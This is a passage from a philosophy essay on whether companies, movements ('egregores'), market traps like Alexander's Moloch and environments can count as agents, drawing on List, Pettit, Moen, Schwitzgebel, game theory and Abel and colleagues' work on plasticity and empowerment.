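Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how a group agent could begin. Pettit says that individuals become a group agent when they undertake to reason together, but this looks like a step that only an existing group agent could take. The puzzle seems less serious if the founders can each agree to this as individuals, just as two friends can agree to carry a sofa together without already being a group agent.

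Moen accepts the impossibility theorem but denies that it shows groups have minds. He points out that directors know the voting procedure and can choose their votes to get the result they want. Suppose the board uses the premise-based procedure and Ben cares mainly about keeping the company out of the new town. He can vote that there aren't enough customers, although he thinks there are. Only Ann will then vote yes on that question, and the shop won't open. If Ben votes honestly and the shop opens, Moen infers that Ben cared more about having the company accept his view of the customers than about keeping it out of the town. Whoever sets the agenda also has influence. If Ben chairs the meeting, he can put only the final question to a vote and be sure to win while voting honestly.

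Moen claims that the outcome depends on what the directors care about, whichever procedure they use. If Ben and Cara both care most about the conclusion, the shop doesn't open under either procedure. If each cares most about the premise they accept, it opens under both, because each will vote for a conclusion they reject so that the company accepts that premise.

However, this works only because Ben and Cara have the same kind of preference. Suppose Ben cares most about the conclusion, while Cara mainly wants the company to accept that there are enough bakers. If they vote on the premises, Ben votes against both and the shop doesn't open. If they vote only on the conclusion, Cara joins Ann in voting yes, because that commits the company to her view about the bakers, and the shop opens. So the procedure can change the outcome, though Moen could say that it is still only part of the situation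 in which the directors make their choices.

Moen also appeals to Dennett's principle that we should ascribe no more intelligence or rationality to something than we need to understand what it does. Since we can explain the board's decision by what the directors want, he sees no need for a corporate mind. But Nozick's Martians, who can explain everything we do by the motions of our particles, could likewise see no need for human minds. Moen answers that directors respond strategically to their circumstances and neurons don't. This is a good reason to study a company's directors more often than a person's neurons, but it doesn't show that something made of agents can't be an agent. A landlord can often use the bakery company's plans to predict whether it will renew its lease, without finding out what Ben wants.

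Sometimes, though, we can explain a company's decision only by considering its directors separately. Suppose three directors vote on whether there are enough customers and whether there are enough bakers to open a shop. All three believe there are enough customers, but Ben and Cara don't think there are enough bakers. Neither knows how the other will vote, so each votes no on both questions to try to stop the shop from opening. The company has then rejected a claim that all its directors believe and that its sales figures may plainly support. From the intentional stance, this looks like a malfunction. Moen is right that this limits how well we can predict companies by treating them as agents. It would show that companies aren't agents only if such failures were common enough to make the predictions unreliable.

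### Consciousness and self-maintenance

Surveys are a poor guide to whether a company could feel anything, so some philosophers have tried to settle the question by argument.

Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists think consciousness depends on how matter is organised, and most would accept that beings very unlike us could have it. Schwitzgebel imagines intelligent aliens whose heads contain millions of insects instead of neurons, and others whose brains are spread across separate limbs that signal to each other with light. If these aliens could be conscious, it is hard to see why a country couldn't be just because its parts are people with gaps between them. The United States takes in information about its surroundings, monitors its own condition, pursues goals and defends itself, and its citizens exchange enormous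 amounts of information. A large company does much the same on a smaller scale.

One can accept this reasoning and conclude that materialism is false. A materialist could instead say that a country has the wrong kind of organisation, but would then have to explain what is wrong with it in a way that does not also exclude the aliens.

List (2018) uses integrated information theory to argue that group agents are not conscious. On this theory, consciousness depends on how integrated a system is, meaning how much its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. A system is conscious only if it is more integrated than any of its parts and any larger system that contains it. The cells of Ann's brain affect one another far more intricately than she, Ben and Cara do in a meeting, so Ann is conscious and the board isn't. List calls his argument tentative, and it depends on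 a disputed theory with some odd consequences. For example, if the directors exchanged information quickly and intricately enough, the board would become conscious and the directors would stop being conscious.

List thinks companies are agents even if they feel nothing. Searle's view of the mind would rule this out, since he would treat a company's beliefs as derived from those of conscious people. His view seems right about the words in a sales forecast, which mean what they do because people use them that way. But the forecast can affect what the company does even when nobody is thinking about it, for example by making a computer order more flour.

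Companies do surprisingly well by the standards of the biological view. If a bakery chain stops selling bread, it can't pay for flour or wages, its staff leave, and soon nobody is left to bake, deliver or keep the accounts. Each of these activities depends on others and would stop without them, as Barandiaran and colleagues require. The company also chooses whom to employ, and so partly sets its own boundary. When trade is bad, it can change its dealings with its surroundings by cutting prices or closing a shop, whereas a thermostat does nothing comparable to keep itself going.

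The company's goals are less clearly its own. The founders of a company set up to make a single film may intend to close it once they have sold the film. Closing is then a success by a standard the founders chose, as the householder chose 20 degrees. Even if a company is healthy and its founders meant it to last, the shareholders can vote to sell everything and divide the money. A defender of the biological view could say that this vote kills the company as a farmer kills a cow, which had goals of its own until then. The comparison fits the film company badly, because the same people set its goal and decided when it would end.

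### Which organisations qualify?

These differences suggest that some companies are better candidates for agency than others. In a personal blog essay, *Ogregores and Agency (Greenbriar 2)*, De Vries (2025) calls organisations that behave as agents "ogregores" and places them between thermostats and people. He presents this as a useful way to think and make predictions, and doesn't claim that organisations really have intentions. He adds that in a very small company, the owners are the agents rather than the company.

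Under a test from the philosopher Manuel DeLanda, an organisation is the relevant actor if its policies and daily routines would stay the same when the people in its positions of authority were replaced. A large supermarket chain that keeps the same pricing policy under three chief executives would pass, while a bakery that changes completely when its owner's daughter takes over would fail.

Whether a pattern persists when the people in charge change is a reasonable test of whether it belongs to the organisation or to particular people, but it doesn't show that the pattern has a goal. An office may keep collecting a form for years after anyone has a use for it, whoever is in charge. De Vries mentions that the large technology companies have been investing in AI data centres in similar ways, apparently regardless of who runs them. But if competition would push any company in their position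 to do the same, we may learn more from studying the market than from asking what each company wants.

De Vries reports a better suggestion from Dale Hatfield, that people inside a company take the intentional stance toward it and so make it more predictable from that stance. Employees ask themselves what "Legal is going to say" or what "Finance wants" and adjust their work to suit the answer, which helps produce the behaviour they expected. This does not happen with a thermostat, whose switch works the same way whatever we think it wants.

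### Legal persons and blame

Being an agent is different from being a legal person, which is something that can have legal rights and duties, such as owning property or being sued. In 1896 the House of Lords held that a company was legally separate from Aron Salomon, a bootmaker who owned almost all of its shares and ran it. The ruling did not change who made the company's decisions. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with human representatives to act for it. A criminal gang may plan and carry out robberies for years without being a legal person.

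Agency theory, an economic theory of the corporation, uses "agent" in a confusingly different sense, to mean someone who acts on another's behalf, as managers do for shareholders. Hill (2024) writes in *Hidden Fallacies in the Agency Theory of the Corporation* that this theory has dominated thinking about companies for more than forty years and treats the corporation as a fictitious financial vehicle held together by contracts. Hill objects that its focus on self-serving managers may blind us to other problems that corporations cause. The theory doesn't rule out companies being agents in the philosophical sense, because contracts might organise people into something that acts.

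The law can change when a company is guilty of a crime without changing the company's capacity to act. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company. But English courts would convict a company of manslaughter only if they could identify a guilty senior individual, and the prosecution failed. Parliament changed this rule in 2007, so courts can now consider how senior managers organised the company's work as a whole.

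De Vries thinks fatal disasters are perhaps the most striking examples of corporate agency. They are odd examples, because nobody at the ferry company, and presumably not the company itself, aimed to sink the ship. If agency is the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, the company's timetable is better evidence of it than the sinking. But the company meant to send the ferry out and sent it with the doors open, so the sinking could still count as something it did unintentionally, just as you might unintentionally alert a burglar by turning on a light.

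Caulfield and Laufer (2019) complain that some writers on corporate moral agency justify their conclusions only by their desire to hold companies responsible. The complaint is fair, because wanting to punish a company isn't evidence that it is an agent. We also don't need to settle whether a company is an agent before making it pay compensation. After a gas leak at its Indian subsidiary's plant in Bhopal in 1984, Union Carbide agreed to pay $470 million in 1989, and in 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former employees of the subsidiary of causing death by negligence. The settlement and the convictions could both be justified even if Ludwig is right that only the people in the company intended anything.

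## Egregores and environments as agents

A company has rules for which decisions count as its own, so we can learn what it has decided from a vote or a signature. Ideologies and environments have no such rules, so we can infer what they have decided, or whether they decide anything, only from what happens.

### From angels to ideologies

"Egregore" comes from a Greek word meaning "wakeful". In the Book of Enoch, an ancient Jewish text, the Greek word refers to the Watchers, angels who exist independently of any human group. René Guénon, a twentieth-century writer on esoteric religion, says the French occultist Éliphas Lévi first used the word for something that arises from a community, and wrongly derived it from the Latin *grex*, meaning "flock". Occult writers disagree about how independent an egregore is. Some think it exists independently of its members and feeds on their devotion, while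 Guénon thought such a collective force was only an extension of the individuals in the group.

Secular writers now use "egregore" for ideologies, movements and institutions. A blog post, *The Singularity Has Already Happened* (2025), applies the word to Hollywood, Wall Street, Washington and Harvard, and claims that they formed when ideas began to use people as hosts. Even someone who doesn't believe in the angels can ask whether a movement could have aims that its members don't have.

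A religious movement with no leader might have members who are unusually kind to newcomers, tell doubters that doubt is a sign of weak faith, and stop speaking to anyone who leaves. When a newspaper attacks them, they might take it as proof that they are right. These habits all tend to keep members or attract new ones, but otherwise have little in common. Saying that the movement wants to grow unites them, as Bennett's unity condition requires. It also lets us predict that if the movement goes online, leaving will become difficult there too.

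Jan Kulveit, who studies systems of people and AIs, thinks of an agent as anything we can describe briefly and efficiently from the intentional stance. In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024), he gives social movements as an example of agents composed of other agents. He is especially interested in cults, whose members seem to lose some of their agency to the group. Members say they approve of what they are doing, so comparing their preferences with the cult's won't reveal a conflict. Kulveit wants a theory that gives an exact meaning to "The cult wants its members to be more cultish." Social choice theory, which List and Pettit used to study boards and courts, describes how members' views combine into a group's view, but not how a group changes its members.

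The best case for treating egregores as agents is that belonging to a movement can change what its members want, and then their desires can't fully explain the movement. However, something can change people's desires without having any aim, as a cold climate does when it makes people want thick coats. A real cult usually has a leader who wants devoted followers. If we leave the leader out, as Kulveit suggests, it is less clear that anything else wants devoted followers.

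In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a conversation with the language model Claude, Kulveit says he has no satisfactory answer to what makes a collective a real "superagent" rather than a lot of agents in one place. In practice, he asks whether it makes sense to model the collective as an agent. He agrees with Claude that such a model works better for an ant colony or a corporation than for a random crowd.

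People can also make a group more like an agent by treating it as one. In *Patterns of Refactored Agency*, Travers gives the example of a radio report that Pakistan was "becoming our enemy". He calls it a fiction that a whole country has an opinion, but thinks the fiction becomes more accurate as more people believe it. Members of a movement may ask what it requires of them, as employees ask what "Finance wants", but they may disagree on the answer, and a movement has no board to decide who is right. Travers also warns against conspiracy theories, in which people imagine that a group is coordinating when it isn't.

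### Moloch

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) asks why societies keep doing things that everyone in them hates. He takes his title from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, who blames the prisons, smokestacks and asylums of modern life on Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice.

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none of them earns anything. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, they all earn $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, so he earns $999. The others have the same reason to switch theirs off, and if everyone does, they all earn nothing. We can explain the pollution by what each farmer wanted, though someone who saw the lake getting dirtier against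 everybody's wishes might say that something wanted it dirty.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. It argues that niceness could triumph if they were only 95 percent selfish. Whether it would depends on the trap. Suppose a farmer cares as much about someone else losing a dollar as about losing five cents himself. Switching off his filter gains him $299 and costs the other farmers $999, which matters to him only as much as losing about $50 himself. He would have to value each of their dollars at about 30 cents before he left the filter on. If filters were much cheaper, a little kindness would be enough.

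In a more extreme example, Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. Every citizen hates this but obeys because they expect the others to enforce the rules. These expectations keep the system going, though it appears to defend itself. If all the citizens learned at the same time that nobody else would enforce the rules, they could stop at once, and nothing would make them start again.

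The fish farmers are in a different position, because each would gain by polluting even if he were sure the others wouldn't. They need a change in what pollution costs them, while the citizens only need to change what they expect of each other. If we blamed Moloch for both, we might miss this difference. Alexander doesn't believe in Moloch either, but he thinks describing the system as an agent is useful because it makes us notice how unlike an agent it is.

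### Changing the payoffs

We can test whether a group has an aim of its own by making its usual behaviour less rewarding for its members. Suppose two rival shops each decide whether to open on Sundays. If both close, each makes a profit of 3. If only one opens, it makes 5 and the other makes 0. If both open, they share the same customers, pay extra wages and make 1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each shop makes more by opening (defecting) whatever the other does, but both make more if neither opens than if both do.

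| What your shop does | Profit if the other shop closes | Profit if the other shop opens |
|---|---|---|
| Closes | 3 | 0 |
| Opens | 5 | 1 |
| Opens and pays a fine of 3 | 2 | −2 |

Without a fine, you make more by opening whatever your rival does. You make 5 rather than 3 if your rival closes, and 1 rather than 0 if your rival opens. Both shops therefore open, and an observer might say that the high street wants to trade all week. If the council introduces a fine of 3 for opening on a Sunday, you make more by closing whatever your rival does. You make 3 rather than 2 if your rival closes, and 0 rather than −2 if your rival opens. Both shops therefore close, and each makes 3 instead of 1.

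If the high street had wanted Sunday trading, we would expect it to look for another way to get it, such as persuading the council to drop the fine. Instead, one equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, has replaced another. With a fine of 1.5, a shop would earn 3.5 by opening alone, but each would lose 0.5 if both opened, so each would want to open only if the other closed. The result depends on the payoffs each time, and adding that the high street prefers one result doesn't improve our predictions.

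The test is easy to misuse. One of the shopkeepers might try to get round the fine by calling his shop a café, because opening alone without a fine would still bring him 5. He would be looking for another route to his own goal. To find evidence of an egregore, we would need to see the group get round an obstacle in a way that its members' own desires and fears didn't explain. A negative result isn't conclusive either. A mouse may stop going for cheese when the floor shocks it, even if it wanted the cheese. Several small obstacles would make a better test than one large one.

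Suppose a city bans the leaderless movement from recruiting in the street, and it starts recruiting online. If the members sincerely want converts, their own desires explain the change. If they would all rather stop but each fears what the others would say, they are much like the citizens who give themselves shocks. We don't need to suppose in either case that the movement itself wants anything, although talking as if it does may be quicker.

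### Selection and Mother Nature

Sometimes a way round an obstacle appears although nobody was looking for one. Chain letters promise good luck to people who copy them and bad luck to those who don't. If the post office starts destroying letters that ask for money, versions that don't ask for money will spread instead. This happens simply because people wrote different versions and some of them got through, though it may look as if the chain letter found a way round the post office.

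In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that ideas, which he called memes, can spread in this way. A movement's slogans may become more effective for recruitment because people repeat the ones that attract attention and forget the rest. Alexander makes a similar point about groups, using the example of an island of rats that write poetry. When food runs short, a sect that gives up art to look for food loses fewer of its young. After enough generations the art is gone, though no rat wanted to abolish it.

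If we can show that a movement's slogans varied and that some versions spread faster because of how they differed, explaining the movement by selection is better than saying that it wants to grow. When people rewrite slogans on purpose, as they often do, we also need to know what they were trying to do.

Biologists sometimes describe natural selection as an agent, "Mother Nature", who chooses the fittest variants. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes this from treating an organism as an agent, as when we say that a bird builds a nest to raise chicks. He thinks we can justify treating an organism as an agent if its traits work together toward a single end, but he is more doubtful about treating natural selection as one.

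Natural selection does better than the high street when we block its usual route. If doctors use an antibiotic that kills bacteria by getting inside them, strains that pump it out may spread, and so may strains that break it down. But this needn't involve any search for a solution. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of *E. coli* and exposed them to a virus. Most had few survivors or none, but some had a great many. We would expect this if resistant mutants had appeared by chance before the virus arrived, some early enough to leave many descendants. If the virus had caused the mutations, the number of survivors would have varied much less between cultures.

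Mother Nature also has trouble if her goal is supposed to be fitness. Let the numbers in the first two rows of the table stand for offspring, and suppose that animals meet in pairs at random. If a fraction *x* of them cooperate, a cooperator has 3*x* offspring on average, and a defector has

5*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x*

Defectors always average 1 + *x* more offspring than cooperators, so the cooperators die out. The average number of offspring falls from 3, when everyone cooperates, to 1, when everyone defects. A breeder who wanted fertile animals would have removed the defectors as soon as they appeared. Saying instead that Mother Nature wants whichever type currently has more offspring to spread only restates natural selection and adds that she wanted it.

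### Swapping the agent and the environment

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, show that an agent and its environment differ little if we look only at the signals that pass between them. They define an agent as a function that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible action. An environment is a function that does the same for each possible observation. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" therefore turns every agent into an environment, and vice versa.

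They then measure how much each side influences the other. If *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on are the signals from one side, and *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the replies, the directed information from *X* to *Y* over *n* steps is

I(*X* → *Y*) = Σ I(*X*₁, …, *X*ᵢ ; *Yᵢ* | *Y*₁, …, *Y*ᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs from *i* = 1 to *n*. Each term measures how much the *X* signals so far reduce our uncertainty about the next *Y* signal, beyond what the earlier *Y* signals already do. Suppose each morning is equally likely to be wet or dry, whatever happened before, and a man carries an umbrella on wet days but not on dry ones. The weather determines what he does, so each day adds one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. In the other direction, his past choices don't help predict today's weather, so the total is zero.

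An agent's plasticity is how much its observations influence its actions, and its empowerment is how much its actions can influence what it observes. In his dealings with the weather, the man has plasticity but no empowerment, while the weather has empowerment but no plasticity. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity always equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment always equals the environment's plasticity.

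They then speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both. But if one system in a pair has some of both, so must the other. By this test, the man with the umbrella isn't an agent, because he doesn't affect the weather. A thermostat and a room with unpredictable draughts would both be agents, since each affects the other.

One could reply that the man would influence other things, such as his barber, whereas the weather wouldn't respond to anyone who carried an umbrella. Abel and colleagues let us measure plasticity across a range of environments, although *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) considers one agent in one environment. The reply lets us count the man as an agent, but it doesn't exclude the room, which would respond to any heater.

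The measures also ignore the purpose of the influence. Abel and colleagues imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light goes on or off at random. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely. The environment can have the most influence on the mouse in the room with the random light. An opponent who set the light to mislead the mouse could have no more influence than that, and might have less. To distinguish the opponent from chance, we have to ask whether the light would be set differently if its effects on the mouse were different.

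### An opponent or the weather

Abel and colleagues also use the example of two poker players, Alice and Bob, each of whom is the other's environment. Bob can predict Alice better by supposing that she wants his chips. If he starts folding whenever she bets heavily, he should expect her to bet heavily with worse cards. But he has no reason to expect more rain if he starts leaving his umbrella at home. So an environment can be an agent if it is another poker player, but supposing that the weather is hostile doesn't help us predict it.

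Treating the weather as hostile can still help us decide what to do. In a game against nature, a player's result depends on their choice and on some condition that nobody chooses. One cautious rule, maximin, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as you would if nature always tried to hurt you.

The anthropologist William Davenport applied game theory to a Jamaican fishing village in 1960. The captains could set their pots in the inner fishing grounds, the outer grounds or both. The outer grounds had better fish, but a strong current sometimes destroyed the pots there. Davenport estimated a captain's average monthly profit in pounds.

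| Where the pots are | Current runs | No current | Average if it runs a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner grounds | 17.3 | 11.5 | 12.95 |
| Outer grounds | −4.4 | 20.6 | 14.35 |
| Both | 5.2 | 17.0 | 14.05 |

A captain who had to choose one option by the maximin rule would stay in the inner grounds, where he would make at least 11.5. He could do better by choosing at random each time, with a probability of 0.67 for the inner grounds and 0.33 for both. His average would then be about 13.3 whatever the current did:

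0.67 × 17.3 + 0.33 × 5.2 ≈ 0.67 × 11.5 + 0.33 × 17.0 ≈ 13.3

Davenport found that about 69 percent of the crews fished only in the inner grounds, 31 percent fished in both and none fished only in the outer grounds. This split is very close to the best strategy against an intelligent opponent. But critics pointed out that the current was not intelligent. It ran about a quarter of the time, whereas an opponent trying to keep the captains' profits down would have run it 31 percent of the time. It also wouldn't have run more often if all the captains had moved to the outer grounds, where they would have made the most on average.

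The captains may still have been sensible. A man with no savings might accept a pound less a month to avoid losing his pots, especially if he couldn't be sure the current would keep running only a quarter of the time. This gave him a reason to be careful, but no evidence that the sea was trying to ruin him. He would have predicted the current better by recording when it ran.

Many environments contain both agents and events that nobody controls. An investor who has to sell a large number of shares faces unpredictable news, but also traders who may sell first if they hear of her plans. When she says that the market punished her, she may be right that someone took advantage of her position, but it would be more accurate to say which traders did it than to treat the whole market as one opponent.

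### Agency spread across people and things

The sociologist Bruno Latour and his followers count anything that makes a difference as an actor, including a hammer, a basket or a door closer, rather than looking for a single agent (Timaite and Castelle, *Agents without Agency*, 2025). If an office's door closer breaks, the room gets cold, and the staff may have to take turns shutting the door. Latour's approach is useful because it includes the door closer in the explanation of why the room was warm. But his actors are close to agents in the loosest sense, the one that includes acid. A porter would hold the door open for a woman with a pram, whereas the door closer would push it against her, and calling both of them actors doesn't explain that difference.

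Timaite and Castelle also have doubts about Latour. They cite the sociologist Monica Casper's objection that attributing agency to things may distract us from the people who are accountable. If a bank clerk says the system has refused your loan, you can easily forget that someone at the bank chose the rules.

They prefer to treat agency as something that people attribute to each other and to things, under social rules about who can be held to account. In a study they mention, some people who talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others didn't. They conclude that agency isn't a property inside an individual, and that it makes no sense to say that AI systems are gaining agency. They worry that companies will use such talk to avoid blame for what their products do.

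Their view works well for accountability, which does depend partly on a society's rules, but it is less convincing as an account of everything we mean by agency. People's disagreement about whether a chatbot is an agent doesn't show that none of them is right, just as two doctors' disagreement about a patient doesn't show that she has no illness. Alice will bluff more often if Bob keeps folding, whether or not anyone has agreed to call her an agent. A company also wouldn't escape blame just because its product really was an agent. We blame a man who trains his dog to bite the postman, even though the dog does the biting.
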